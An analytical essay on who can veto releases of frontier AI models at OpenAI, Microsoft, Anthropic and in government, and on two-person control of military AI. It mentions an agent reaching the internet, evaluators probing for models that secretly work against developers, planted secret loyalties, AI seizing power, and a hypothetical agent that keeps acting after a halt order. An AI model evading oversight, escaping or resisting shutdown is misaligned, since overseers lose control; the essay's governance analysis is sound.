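Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. In 2021 they set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft reported that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

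Both companies took part in the board, but it isn't publicly clear how many seats each had or whether either could block a release alone.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that the company had run small trials mixing Bing results with answers from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

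According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 reported that Microsoft went ahead with the test after OpenAI had advised against it. If so, an objection from one of the two parties was not enough to stop the test.

Microsoft could do this because it could run the model without OpenAI's help, whereas Britain could not have armed a Thor missile without the American officer's key. The Deployment Safety Board had an approval procedure but apparently no technical way to enforce it. The companies could have set Microsoft's servers to load a new model only if both had digitally signed it. Approval afterwards is no substitute for approval beforehand, although the harm in this case was probably small and Microsoft could have switched the test off.

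OpenAI's own directors also seem to have been left out. Windows Central relayed a report that Altman had been with them without mentioning the test, and that this may have contributed to his dismissal in 2023. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

### The panel to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board could declare AGI alone. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to want somebody else to check.

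The panel could have blocked a declaration of AGI, but OpenAI could still have sold a far more capable model without consulting the panel, as long as it didn't call the model AGI. The arrangement protected Microsoft's income and did little to protect people a dangerous model might harm.

The companies amended their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its progress. This removed the panel's main purpose. Neither company appears to have named any panel members or asked the panel for a verdict.

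### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its first duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

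By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many admired Altman, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for his return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

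The directors had formal authority to remove Altman, but their decision lasted only five days because they needed employees to run the company and Microsoft to supply money and computers. Either could do enough damage to the company to make the directors back down. Altman could not legally replace the directors, but the result was nearly the same as if he could.

This is weaker evidence about release decisions than it may seem. The directors explained very little, even to staff, and people will tolerate the delay of one product more readily than the loss of a popular leader. A board that published test results showing a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have kept its employees' support. But a chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another, and a board that cannot credibly threaten to dismiss him may hesitate to overrule him.

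A month after the November crisis, OpenAI published a safety framework that gave the board the right to reverse the leadership's decisions, ETV Bharat reported. The framework clarified the board's formal authority, but unclear authority had not been the problem in the crisis.

### Who decides at OpenAI now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders examines the evidence on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

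The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Under the framework, he can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore only advises. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Even if the group had a veto, it would fail the replacement test, because the chief executive could decline to reappoint a member who used it.

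OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the chief executive does not appoint it. In 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a model's launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that included the committee's power to halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk limits.

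On paper, the committee can block a release, and its members have relevant expertise. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined in 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. But OpenAI does not need the committee's consent for each release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, so a release can go ahead unless either of them intervenes. That may be adequate for a model that customers use through OpenAI's servers, because the company can withdraw the model later. If OpenAI published the weights, it could not withdraw them, so the committee would have to intervene beforehand.

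OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current practice. A model passes through three stages, which are research, internal use and external release. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must both undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group sometimes examines these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The post gives the advisory group the final word on one matter, whether to disclose an incident when employees disagree about it.

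Both bodies depend on employees for most of their evidence. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, apparently over how they had shared information while working with an outside organisation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the two bodies and a third council, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But if employees are afraid to speak, the two bodies will learn less, whatever powers they have.

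The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, OpenAI could release the models anyway because no outsider had to receive the assessments first.

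OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of its agents reached the internet. This is evidence that its leaders will sometimes restrain themselves, but not that anyone else could have forced them to.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given decisions about dangerous models to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 but appears to have kept this basic division. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, receive the risk assessments and can question them.

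| Body | How its members are chosen | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | By the board | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | By the chief executive or his designee | Advises |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | From the Foundation's directors | Can halt a release, but need not approve one |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive, and the officer is a senior employee | Decide together |
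| Anthropic's board | By the trust and the shareholders | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the existing trustees | Advises, and can choose a majority of the board |

If Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to a release, the officer has something close to a veto, which nobody on OpenAI's advisory group has. But it is hard to call Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, independent. He founded the company with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Both own large stakes in it, and they read the same reports from the same staff. Each may catch the other's oversights, but they would probably share a mistaken belief about a model or about how badly the company needs to release it.

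The trustees are more independent because they don't profit from a launch. Their strongest power is to choose directors, who could then overrule or replace Amodei. This could change how the company behaves over a year or two, but it is too slow to settle a dispute over a release planned for next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

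The rewritten policy provides for outside experts to review some of Anthropic's risk reports and criticise them publicly. This gives Anthropic a reason to argue its case carefully, but it can still release a model the reviewers consider unsafe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" can follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before launch, which gives them better evidence about it than most outsiders have.

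Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first. It pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with. Accenture may do honest work, but it has a lot to lose by offending Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators that would pay their own costs.

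OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward.
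- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

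A researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the four has access to Slack, where OpenAI employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that no standards for such work exist yet. OpenAI has a reasonable concern that evaluators with free access could leak commercial secrets, but a list of approved employees lets the company influence which evidence an outsider hears.

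thezvi considers these arrangements far short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They are also short of a say over release. OpenAI can launch a model the day after Apollo reports a serious problem. The likeliest effect is indirect, because a critical report might worry customers, employees or the Safety and Security Committee, which does have the power to act. Transluce and OpenAI hope to run a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions.

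### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page text commits the companies to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

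None of the accord's four layers requires anyone's consent before a model is released. In the text reprinted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems. A determined committee might take that duty as a reason to hold back a model, but the auditor could not. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the company, which chooses its auditor, could prefer one that has never found serious problems.

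The accord also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its main effect so far may be on OpenAI, which linked its four agreements to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits. This is a firmer basis for outside scrutiny because a company cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But the law does not appear to require a favourable audit before release. An auditor checks whether the developer is keeping its safety commitments and reports the result, much as a financial auditor reports on a company's accounts without approving its next product.

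Models can be released between periodic audits. R&D World (2026) reported that one tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases in 2026 at 49 days. At that rate, an auditor who visited once a year would find about seven new models at each visit.

### How Washington can stop a model

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days. Officials measure these capabilities with a classified benchmark. The order calls the scheme a "voluntary framework", according to R&D World, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model despite officials' objections.

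President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results. PPC Land (2026) calls the June order a full circle, but the new review is optional, which makes it weaker than Biden's requirement. Neither order required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

On 12 June, ten days after the June order, the government used another means to stop a model. It issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access worldwide. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed.

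The directive is the clearest case of an outsider overruling a developer. The officials had a keyholder's power, since Anthropic could neither ignore nor replace them. But they lacked the evidence a keyholder needs, because they acted on another company's discovery without a systematic evaluation showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous than similar models. They also acted after release, when someone could already have used the model to cause harm.

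The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would create a more regular procedure. The government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The power to block a release would therefore belong to the secretary. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require the auditor or the government to decide before launch whether a model should be released to the public.

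Since October, developers have asked for more government involvement but have not settled who could veto a release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state described as a loss of control. The lawsuit may change how OpenAI behaves, but it does not give the state a say in each release.

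InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December, Altman and Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do. Amodei had presented his own legislative proposals on the pace of development a few hours earlier.

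OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges they are hard to compare between companies. A regulator relying on these figures would be in the same position as an approver who reads only the requester's summary.

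### The developer's conflict of interest

The main argument for an outside veto is that a developer receives much of the benefit of a release but bears only part of the risk. Suppose a launch would earn a company $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe harm. The expected damage is $2 billion. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its expected loss is only $500 million. The company would still expect to gain by releasing the model, even though the public might be better off if it waited.

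The numbers are invented, and executives also care about their reputations and about avoiding deaths. But no internal committee removes the difference between the two sums, because directors answer to a company that needs revenue and the Responsible Scaling Officer owns shares in it.

Competition makes the problem worse. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its own. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer were subject to a veto, each would have less reason to fear losing the market to others by being cautious. OpenAI makes a similar argument for common standards, according to InfoCom.

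### Delay, capture and state power

Delay is a serious drawback when developers release models so often. The median gap between releases is 49 days, so a 30-day review would take up about 61% of it, and a 90-day review would last nearly as long as two gaps. Regulators can reduce the delay by working alongside the developer's own testers, but some delay would remain. Sexton, who favours mandatory review, notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

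Delaying a release can also leave people less safe. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. If a regulator had held the model back for three months, those flaws might have stayed open while criminals looked for them. Sexton suggests releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. This would preserve much of the benefit, though every additional partner adds another chance of a leak.

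An outside reviewer can also come to serve the company it reviews. Independent verification organisations would collect fees from the developers they audit, so a strict one might lose customers. One remedy is to have every developer pay into a common fund and a regulator assign the auditors. A public agency doesn't depend on these fees but can be too weak to form its own judgement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million.

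Whether an agency's silence counts as approval is especially important when the agency is underfunded. If developers may release a model unless the agency objects within 30 days, a busy agency will let through models it has barely examined. If they must wait for a signature, the same agency will hold up safe models for months. Congress would have to pay for enough staff before either rule could work well.

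A state veto also concentrates power in the government. Officials could withhold approval until a company changed its political behaviour, or delay its release to help a rival they preferred. Sexton asks whether the administration would have treated OpenAI as it treated Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the Fable 5 directive, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss because the government failed to explain itself.

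The law could limit a veto to make such abuse harder. It could list the dangers that justify a refusal, require written reasons and let the developer appeal to a court. It could also divide the power between two bodies, such as a government agency and an auditor that neither the developer nor the White House appoints. Either could stop a release for 30 days, but both would have to agree to extend the ban. A politically motivated agency could then delay a model by a month but could not keep it off the market alone. However, a developer that captured the auditor could wait out the month and release a dangerous model.

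That risk may be acceptable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the agency could act again if the danger became clearer. It is much harder to accept when a developer wants to publish the weights, since no later order can recall the copies. Both bodies should have to consent before a developer publishes weights.

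## Command of military AI systems

In a military AI system, the act that most needs a second person's consent is an order to use force. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that replacing soldiers with machines could leave so few people in control of an army that someone could capture it by compromising just one of them.

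### Torges's argument

Human armed forces contain many people who can refuse an order. When headquarters orders the capture of an island, each level of command breaks this into smaller orders until somebody steers a ship to a set of coordinates. The system depends on obedience, but officers keep a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupt order therefore does not automatically reach the whole force.

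Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, used his own judgement in 1983 when his screen showed five American missiles on their way. Protocol required him to report the launch. Rodriguez recounts, in the introduction to an interview with Paul Scharre, that Petrov doubted a real attack would be so small and did not report it. The alarm was false, although nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning. The history of military coups is less encouraging, because every successful one needed soldiers who went along with it. Torges himself calls the room for independent judgement marginal.

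His second premise is that automation removes this room. The US Air Force plans for one crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. If a drone "mothership" were given a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, it could plan every movement and attack without a human. The nearest human would then be one level further up. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software that can direct 10,000 vehicles removes much of the practical need for the officers in between.

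This premise assumes that the machines obey perfectly. Designers could build them to refuse certain orders, which Torges counts among the remedies. But the person who decides whether to include those refusals may well be the commander whose orders they would block.

Replacing officers with machines concentrates control over the force. Suppose an order to surround parliament has to pass through ten officers, each 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, all ten obey about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the order gets through 81% of the time (0.9²). Real officers influence one another, so one officer's refusal or obedience can lead others to do the same. Torges stresses that the danger grows well before full automation, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

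An outside attacker could then hack one of those points, an insider at the top could use the force to stage a coup, or the autonomous systems could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of their own. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* gives some independent support to the worry about hackers. It found that systems for commanding non-nuclear forces are becoming faster, more connected and more vulnerable, and that they rely on commercial satellites and cloud services outside the military's direct control. These conditions make a break-in more likely, but they don't show that one break-in would give an attacker control of a decisive share of an army.

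Armed forces could avoid the problem by keeping more people in the chain. Torges doubts they will, because machines don't tire and a country whose rival automates may feel forced to follow. The pace of recent operations makes this plausible. War on the Rocks cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 American strikes in 38 days of a campaign against Iran, or about 342 a day. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, claims to have since raised its pace to 5,000 targets in a single day.

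### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states already had to manage overwhelming force in a few hands, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

He calls the first *integrity of command*, meaning that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each drone could check an order's digital signature before moving, and engineers could harden the networks that carry the orders. A hacker without the key could then do little, but the drones would still accept an order to attack parliament if it were signed by a general who holds the key.

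*Containment* limits how much of the force anyone can reach by compromising one point. If ten control centres can each command 100 of an army's 1,000 drones, someone who steals one centre's credentials can command only a tenth of the drones. But if all ten centres run the same software, one flaw may give an attacker access to all of them. Torges therefore also wants to avoid shared vulnerabilities, which in this example would mean using different software in different centres. The centres would then be less compatible, so one could not easily take over another's drones in battle.

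*Soundness of command* is a check on orders from the top. Either more than one party must agree before the force can act, or those further down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect the commander's control. Rulers who feared their generals have often split their armies for this reason, as Saddam Hussein did with his Republican Guard. Soundness, by contrast, restrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it. The American nuclear system fits this prediction because its codes and paired officers restrain everyone except the president.

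A president may be happy to limit how many drones each general can command, but would resist a limit on the president's own share as much as a second signature. A second signature can still appeal to commanders if it protects them from impostors. For example, a president who worries about a faked voice giving orders might welcome an official who confirms that an order is real. The official would check where the order came from, as missile crews do, but would have no say in whether it was wise.

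A legislature has more leverage before an automated force is built. It can make a second keyholder a condition of funding the force, while nobody knows which future president the condition will restrain. Once a president commands the force, the legislature has to take away a power the president already has.

### *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a broader argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which covers AI companies and civilian government as well as armies. Anyone who has seized a country so far has needed many people to cooperate, and they argue that advanced AI could remove that need. They name three risk factors:

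- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Torges's perfectly obedient army is an example.
- Somebody could plant a secret loyalty in models that other institutions, including the armed forces, then adopt.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that companies give several independent groups access to their most capable models, along with information about what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power. Companies should also write rules against assisting a coup into their models' specifications, and their security should hold even against senior executives. The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive,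 and avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

That last recommendation limits how much of the force each person can command, which is different from a two-person rule. Giving ten generals a tenth of the drones each would satisfy it only if no president could alone give orders to all ten. Applied literally, it requires either a second person to approve the president's orders or some drones that the president cannot command.

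Buying from several suppliers also helps less if they all build on the same company's model. The government would have to ask which model each product contains, because a hidden fault in a shared model could affect every supplier's weapons at once.

One objection to the plan is that every additional group with access to a very capable model might misuse it or let someone steal it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights and letting outsiders use the model under supervision on the company's own servers. They can't eliminate the risk, because outsiders who are supervised too tightly couldn't use the model as a counterweight.

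Whoever controls a model's weights can also retrain it to ignore the rules written into it, and a coup leader inside the company or the army would have a strong motive to do so. The recommendation about security against executives therefore matters more than the wording of the rules.

Other critics think AI seizing power for itself is the greater danger. If an AI system took over a country and handed power to the person who asked for it, that would at least show that its developers had learned to make it obey. But people plotting a coup have to keep their plans secret, so they can't ask many others to supervise the AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and access that a lawful government might withhold, which would make it easier for a disobedient system to take power for itself.

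Divided control can also obstruct a lawful government. If a second official must consent before the army acts against an armed rebellion, a sympathiser in that post could protect the rebels by refusing. The risk depends on which orders need consent and how quickly someone else can replace an absent or disloyal official.

### What the present rules require

The main American rules on military AI call for human judgement or control, but none of them requires two people to order an attack. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closest. It requires three senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for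 the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. A weapon whose algorithms or targets later change substantially needs a new review.

Each official appears to have a veto, but they are not very independent because they all serve under the same defence secretary and president. They also approve the weapon rather than its use, so once they have approved a drone, the directive doesn't require a second person to sign off on sending a thousand of them into battle. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, so software that plans operations or passes on orders may not be reviewed, even though this is the kind of software Torges worries about.

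The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the publication that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver when it reissued the directive in 2023.

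The 2023 version is valid for up to ten years, and a commentary in The Cipher Brief still treated it as the benchmark in March 2026. But the Pentagon can rewrite this policy on its own, as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set by law a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, so that an official could not quietly lower it.

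The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't guarantee that even one person approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the reissue, pointed out that the policy had never required a "human in the loop". An officer may satisfy the directive by switching on a weapon and setting its limits some time before it fires.

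Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. One officer turning one key would count as positive human action, and the requirement for two officers comes from older rules. Section 1638 does not give anyone a say in the president's decision.

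In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Michael Depp call this a "valuable first step" in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials treat it as only a starting point and discuss how AI is entering early-warning and command systems. A leader who decided alone after reading an AI system's assessment of an attack would still fully comply with the statement.

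| Rule | Act it covers | Whose involvement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Developing and fielding certain autonomous weapons | Three officials, twice, unless waived |
| Directive 3000.09, general policy | Using force | "Appropriate" human judgement, with no number |
| Section 1638 | Carrying out the president's nuclear decision | Human action, with no number |
| US–China statement | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control, with no number |

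### Requiring two parties to commit a large force

Two people could in principle approve every strike. At 5,000 strikes a day and ten minutes per reviewer, that would take about 1,667 hours of work a day, or roughly 139 people on 12-hour shifts. An army can supply that many people, but in ten minutes they could do little more than read the targeting software's output. Investigating each target properly might take hours.

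Approvers would also get used to saying yes. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares them with the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s. The machine stopped so often with unexplained errors that operators habitually pressed "P" to proceed, sometimes dozens of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. A second operator with the same display and the same habit would probably have pressed "P" too.

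A more practical rule would cover the few orders that could turn an army against its own government. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones. A brigade commander could use up to 200 without further approval, and the rest would stay locked until two keyholders signed an order. The keyholders might be the president and the defence secretary for operations abroad, but for operations inside the country, the second should be someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a leader of the legislature.

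The system would have to add up related orders, because a commander could otherwise issue five orders for 200 drones each, just as a bank clerk can split a large payment into small ones. The same two keyholders would have to approve software updates, since an update could delete the check for a second signature.

This rule would cause little delay in the cases that matter most for coups. Moving thousands of drones into a capital takes planning, and a government that faces no attack can wait an hour for a second opinion. In a war, the keyholders could authorise a large force to operate in a named region for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and let its commanders fight without asking again. An enemy might try to kill one keyholder to paralyse the army, so each would need a deputy whom the other keyholder can't choose.

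The two keyholders also need separate evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an IAPS memo on software that recommends military actions, lists misidentified targets and unintended escalation among the dangers "even where a human remains formally in control". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) add in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who rely on the same models lose the diversity of judgement that would let one of them notice what the models miss. If one system wrongly told both the president and a legislator that a crowd outside parliament was an armed uprising, both signatures would rest on the same mistake. The legislator would need a source outside the army's network, which could be as simple as a phone call to the city's police chief.

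### A missile 28 seconds away

A two-person rule is hardest to apply to a defensive system that has to respond in seconds. A ship's radar may first detect a sea-skimming missile about 25 kilometres away. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 28 seconds. If two officers took 15 seconds each, one after the other, the missile would hit before the second officer had decided. Even if they decided at the same time, they would use more than half the time available and might lose the chance of a second shot.

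Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for a weapon that defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises the weapon and it selects objects rather than people as targets.

The two officers can still consent in advance. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI system asks someone to approve a particular strike, it is already far too late for human control. Before the ship enters dangerous waters, its captain and a second officer could agree on limits such as these:

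- The system may fire only at missiles and uncrewed aircraft heading for the ship.
- It may fire only within 30 kilometres of the ship and outside marked flight corridors.
- The permission lasts for 12 hours and covers 40 interceptors.
- Either officer can narrow the limits, but widening or renewing them takes both.

The directive already requires autonomous weapons to keep their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or get more input from an operator if they can't. It doesn't require a second person to agree to the time and the area.

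Consenting early gives the officers hours instead of seconds, so each can check something different. One could ask allies and air traffic controllers about planned flights while the other tests the software on recordings of past attacks. The drawback is that they consent to a category of target, and the system determines what belongs in it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen, because the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. An agreed corridor where the battery could not fire might have saved the aircraft, because the restriction would have applied regardless of the classification.

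Geographic limits also make a defensive system less useful for a coup. Interceptors that work only near a ship at sea can't be used against a parliament. But the limits rely on position data, and an attacker who can falsify the system's satellite position can make it operate outside the permitted area. The limits are equally weak if the captain can change them alone, or if a commander can call any weapon "defensive" to avoid the second signature. The definition of "defensive" should therefore depend on what the weapon can physically hit, not on what its owner intends.

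Letting either keyholder order a halt alone is too risky for a missile defence, because a traitor could switch it off just before an attack. One solution is to let either keyholder take the system out of automatic mode, so that it fires only when somebody approves each shot, but to require the consent of both for a complete shutdown. Leaving automatic mode could still be fatal in a mass attack, so the second keyholder would need an immediate warning, and the two would need to agree beforehand on how to return to automatic mode.

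The system could also stop itself. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points to the "circuit breakers" that stock markets introduced after the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to losses of about $1 trillion. A defensive system could similarly pause after firing ten interceptors in a minute at targets that nobody else has detected. But while an exchange can halt all traders at once, the enemy can keep attacking while a navy's system is paused, so an automatic pause is safer for weapons that attack than for weapons that protect a crew.

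A halt order also has to reach every part of the system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen shows that it has stopped, while a software agent it started earlier keeps redirecting shipments. The article proposes requiring defence programmes to demonstrate, under stress, that revoking permission stops every delegated process and that independent records confirm it. On a ship, one officer could order a halt during an exercise with dummy targets while the other uses a separate radar to count any interceptors launched after the order.

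## Dividing a model or a chip among several owners

A model's owners can make it technically impossible to run the model without shared consent only if none of them holds a complete, readable copy of the weights. They can lock the weights to approved hardware or divide the weights among themselves. Governments could also build shared rules into the chips that run all advanced models, but all of these approaches still require the owners to trust somebody.

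### Releasing a key to approved hardware

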